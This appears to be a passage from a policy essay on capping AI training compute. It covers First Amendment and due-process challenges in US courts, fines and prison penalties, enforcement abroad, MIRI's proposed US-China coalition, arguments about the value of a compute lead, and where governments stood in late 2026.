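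Aguirre's last step, in which an international agency's decisions become law in each country, is harder to fit into the American system. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, lets a two-thirds majority of its members tighten the limits on chemicals it already controls, and the change binds all members. But in 2006 a federal appeals court held that a different kind of decision under the same treaty was not law that American courts could enforce, partly because Congress might not be allowed to hand lawmaking to an international body. It would be safer for an American agency to adopt each new international limit as its own rule.

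### Challenges in American courts

Mark and Scher examine government approval of AI models and secrecy rules for AI research. A cap is simpler than either policy, and most of their findings are favourable to it.

Free speech is the most interesting challenge to a cap. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, which American arms-export rules treated as a weapon. A district court agreed that his program was speech, because researchers exchange ideas by writing code. The appeals court also protected the readable source code but expressly excluded object code, the version that only a machine reads. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question is still open.

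Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms used in training, which engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, because nobody debates a trillion parameters one by one. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architecture may be expressive while its lift shafts and fire exits are not. They also expect courts to protect text written with an AI system's help as the user's own speech.

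A training cap limits how long someone may run certain machines, without restricting the publication of an algorithm or what a model may say. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment doesn't cover hardware at all. Companies would reply that limiting the means of making speech limits the speech. They could cite a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's tax on paper and ink. The tax exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only the largest newspapers paid it, much as only the largest developers would reach a cap. But Minnesota had singled out the press, while a compute cap would apply equally to models that write essays and models that design proteins. A court would probably not consider 10^27 FLOP necessary for free expression.

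An inference cap is slightly more open to a free-speech challenge than a training cap, because it restricts what a system can produce and listeners have rights too. But a system at Aguirre's limit could still write hundreds of millions of words a second.

The research restrictions in MIRI's agreement are much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than its limit on training. A ban on publishing research is a classic prior restraint, which courts presume is unconstitutional and allow only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher say the government might have to convince a judge that misaligned AI meets this test. Scher also helped write the MIRI agreement. Signing a treaty would not help, because the Supreme Court held in 1957 that no treaty can override the Bill of Rights. The United States might therefore be able to enforce the limit on training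 but not the limit on research, and without the research limit, the training limit would become less effective every year.

Due process is a smaller worry. Mark and Scher call the concerns "negligible" for approval rules, but advise regulators to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company whose approved run is half finished has a better claim to a hearing than one that never had permission. The licensing tier below an absolute cap would create many such claims, but the cap itself creates few because it gives nobody permission.

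Criminal penalties raise a separate due process question, because people must be able to tell what a criminal law forbids. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, on the sponsors' own account, systems already in use have the traits their bill would ban. A defendant facing 20 years in prison would certainly raise that argument. A FLOP limit is much clearer, provided the counting rule is clear. Under Aguirre's wide count, whether a developer committed a crime might depend on whether an engineer made a "significant" change to some AI-written text three models ago. A narrower count, or at least a list of exemptions, would be safer in a criminal statute.

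Mark and Scher also think that limits on releasing models are unlikely to raise an equal protection problem, and the same should be true of a cap. Courts generally let legislatures treat large companies differently from small ones if there is any rational reason for it, and an obvious reason here is that dangerous models are expensive to train. Mark and Scher don't discuss whether owners of idle data centres might demand compensation for lost property. Under a high cap, these owners would have a weak case, because they could still rent out every chip for inference or smaller training runs.

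### Fines and prison

The penalties in current laws and bills range from fines that a large company would hardly notice to the end of the company.

| Measure | What it punishes | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar bill | Violating or evading the pause or the ban | "Corporate death penalty" for companies; up to 20 years in prison for people |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill | Deploying an advanced system without complying with a federal testing programme | At least $1 million a day |
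| California SB 27, a bill | Breaking its limits on AI research and development | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or a share of global revenue not yet specified, if greater |
| California SB 53 | Failing to publish or report | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Failing to publish or report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Breaching the duties for general-purpose models | Up to 3% of global annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater |

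The daily fine in the second row comes from Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore train a very large model and use it internally without breaching the ban on deployment, so a cap has to apply its penalties to training itself.

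Flat fines are too small to deter companies from breaking the cap. A fine of $1 million for each day of a 290-day, $1.4 billion run would add only about a fifth to its cost, and a company that expected the model to be worth tens of billions might pay it. Fines set as a share of revenue work better. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, the European maximum is $1.5 billion, enough to double the cost of the run.

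Prison deters executives in a way that fines do not, because the company can't serve the sentence for them. Sanders's office compares its 20-year maximum to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But a prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and outside estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of two or more. It would make sense to reserve prison for people who knowingly break the cap or falsify records, and to fine a developer whose total comes to 1.05 × 10^27 because of an accounting mistake. Aguirre's proposed liability scheme similarly limits criminal penalties to the most egregious conduct.

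He also wants the law to say when a court may order a company to stop developing a dangerous system. Such an order is probably more useful for enforcing a cap than any punishment, because a training run lasts for months and a judge can stop it before the model is finished.

### Training abroad

If one country caps training, developers have a reason to train elsewhere. A company with offices and customers in the United States would gain little by moving its chips to the Gulf, since Congress can regulate what American companies do abroad. A cap would be harder to enforce against a foreign company, or a new one that American engineers start overseas.

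Aguirre's initial request would cover companies based in the United States, those doing business there, and those using chips manufactured there. The last category, read literally, is small because factories in Taiwan make almost all advanced AI chips. A statute should therefore refer to chips that contain American designs or technology. American export rules already apply to many such chips wherever they are made, and the government could refuse to license sales to anyone who broke the cap.

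These measures would hold back companies in friendly countries, but China has its own chip makers and developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up only about six months after an American pause began. If China joined but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. An American cap at 10^27 FLOP would at first reduce the American lead less than a pause would, because American companies could keep working below the cap, and a Chinese company would have to pass GPT-6 Astra before it gained anything from not being capped.

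### How the US-China coalition would work

MIRI's proposed agreement would make the two leading powers, the United States and China, the first members of an Executive Council. The council could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI, but it would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. The wider coalition would include as many countries as possible. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections, and the two countries could also gather their own intelligence on compliance.

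Countries that joined the coalition would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then economic sanctions and visa bans. If these measures failed, the coalition would "disrupt" the development of superintelligence, which against a determined state would presumably mean sabotage or force.

This threat of force is the most troubling part of the plan. Using force against a small country might start a war, and using it against a nuclear power could be as dangerous as the AI project. Scher and colleagues would reply that a superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone. That argument would persuade only those who share their estimate of the danger, and governments would have to agree on that estimate before they could make the threat believable.

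The two founders could also disagree, and one could withdraw. Arms-control treaties usually allow this after a few months' notice, as when the United States left its treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles in 2019. If the departing country still had data centres like today's largest, it could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP less than three weeks after the notice expired. MIRI's agreement makes this a little harder by keeping all large groups of chips in monitored buildings, but inspectors would have to leave if the host government told them to.

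Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI and that the political will for it does not yet exist. They suggest building up to it in stages.

### What a ninefold lead in compute is worth

In a piece for the research group Forethought about slower AI research in general, Parrack relies on the ninefold American lead in compute, which would take years to close. The American lead in methods is only a few months.

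The argument starts from the claim that more compute allows more experiments and more AI researchers, though with diminishing returns. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, so speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. The company could therefore go slower and still keep up. The rest of the country's compute would run AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, in the armed forces. If China put half of its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for every 0.5 that China had, or 17 times as much. If four American companies each matched China separately, the ratio would fall to 14.

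Parrack also doubts that slowing down does much harm. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, some of which a steadier pace might have avoided. And a lead is worth little if Chinese spies can steal the weights, so American companies need time to improve their security.

Parrack considers three objections: China might pool its compute when American companies cannot, export controls might fail, and the United States might lose its lead by accident. On the second, if American companies spent 15% of their compute on research and Chinese companies spent 66%, the two countries would have equal research compute when the American advantage in total compute fell to 4.4 to one. China could reach that ratio by roughly doubling its compute relative to America's, through smuggling, looser export rules or better chips of its own. The third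 objection matters more the longer a slowdown lasts, because American officials would have to notice that the United States was falling behind while Chinese companies kept their best models secret.

Extra chips help a country that limits the share of compute going to research, because 15% of a large stock is still a lot, but they don't help with a fixed limit on training runs. If American law stopped every run at 10^27 FLOP and Chinese law did not, a Chinese company with 200,000 H100s could train a larger model in under five months. American companies could respond with their extra chips only by running more copies of a smaller model. Parrack's case therefore supports a national limit on research compute much better than a national limit on training. For a training limit, Aguirre's threat to lift the pause if other countries refuse to join seems essential.

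### The case against global limits

President Trump rejects international limits on AI. At the United Nations in September 2026, he again opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and called AI a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Many people who dislike his phrasing share the worry that a cap only democracies obey could let a dictatorship dominate the world, if the first country to build superintelligence gains a lasting military advantage.

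The argument assumes that whoever builds a superintelligence will be able to control it. If they can, coming second could be a disaster, but if they can't, coming first brings no benefit and both countries would be better off with a limit. Trump also said that the United States leads China "by a lot", which, if true, makes a short delay less risky. His argument is strongest against a one-sided cap that lasts for years, and much weaker against one that China accepts and American inspectors can verify.

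Dario Amodei, who has long thought about the dangers of AI, calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are great, particularly in medicine, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they could not.

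His first reason, like Trump's, is much weaker if China is bound as well. The second applies to any cap, since some patients whom a better model would have saved will die before it arrives. A high cap delays fewer of these benefits, because developers can build specialised medical models with far less than 10^27 FLOP. His main disagreement with MIRI is over the third reason, because MIRI's researchers think nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Amodei runs a company that profits from continued AI development, but he has also argued for rules that would slow it.

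He wants legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The last two have much the same purpose as a cap. He also wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls. A fixed ceiling on training would conflict with his view once companies reached it, though a cap that rose on a schedule might not.

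### Where governments stood in late 2026

The American government relies on voluntary promises from AI companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of the main AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from hacking into others. The accord does not bind the companies, although Trump called it "almost like a constitution". None of the reported promises limits compute, and on the same day Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly. He was also considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

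The public is more cautious. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

Governments have agreed on little that would lead to a cap. In early September, all members of the G20 endorsed the Carolina Principles, which according to Forkast advise against creating new regulators just for AI and recommend using each industry's existing ones. Aguirre's licensing agency and the department in the Sanders-Casar bill would both contradict that advice. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help if they later want to negotiate limits but does not commit them to any. Singapore has proposed a United Nations convention on AI safety.

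Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it for a "Manchester Compact". In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, the same fear that led Aguirre and MIRI to propose caps. None of the four subjects is a limit on compute, although independent checks would be a first step towards enforcing one. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI law.
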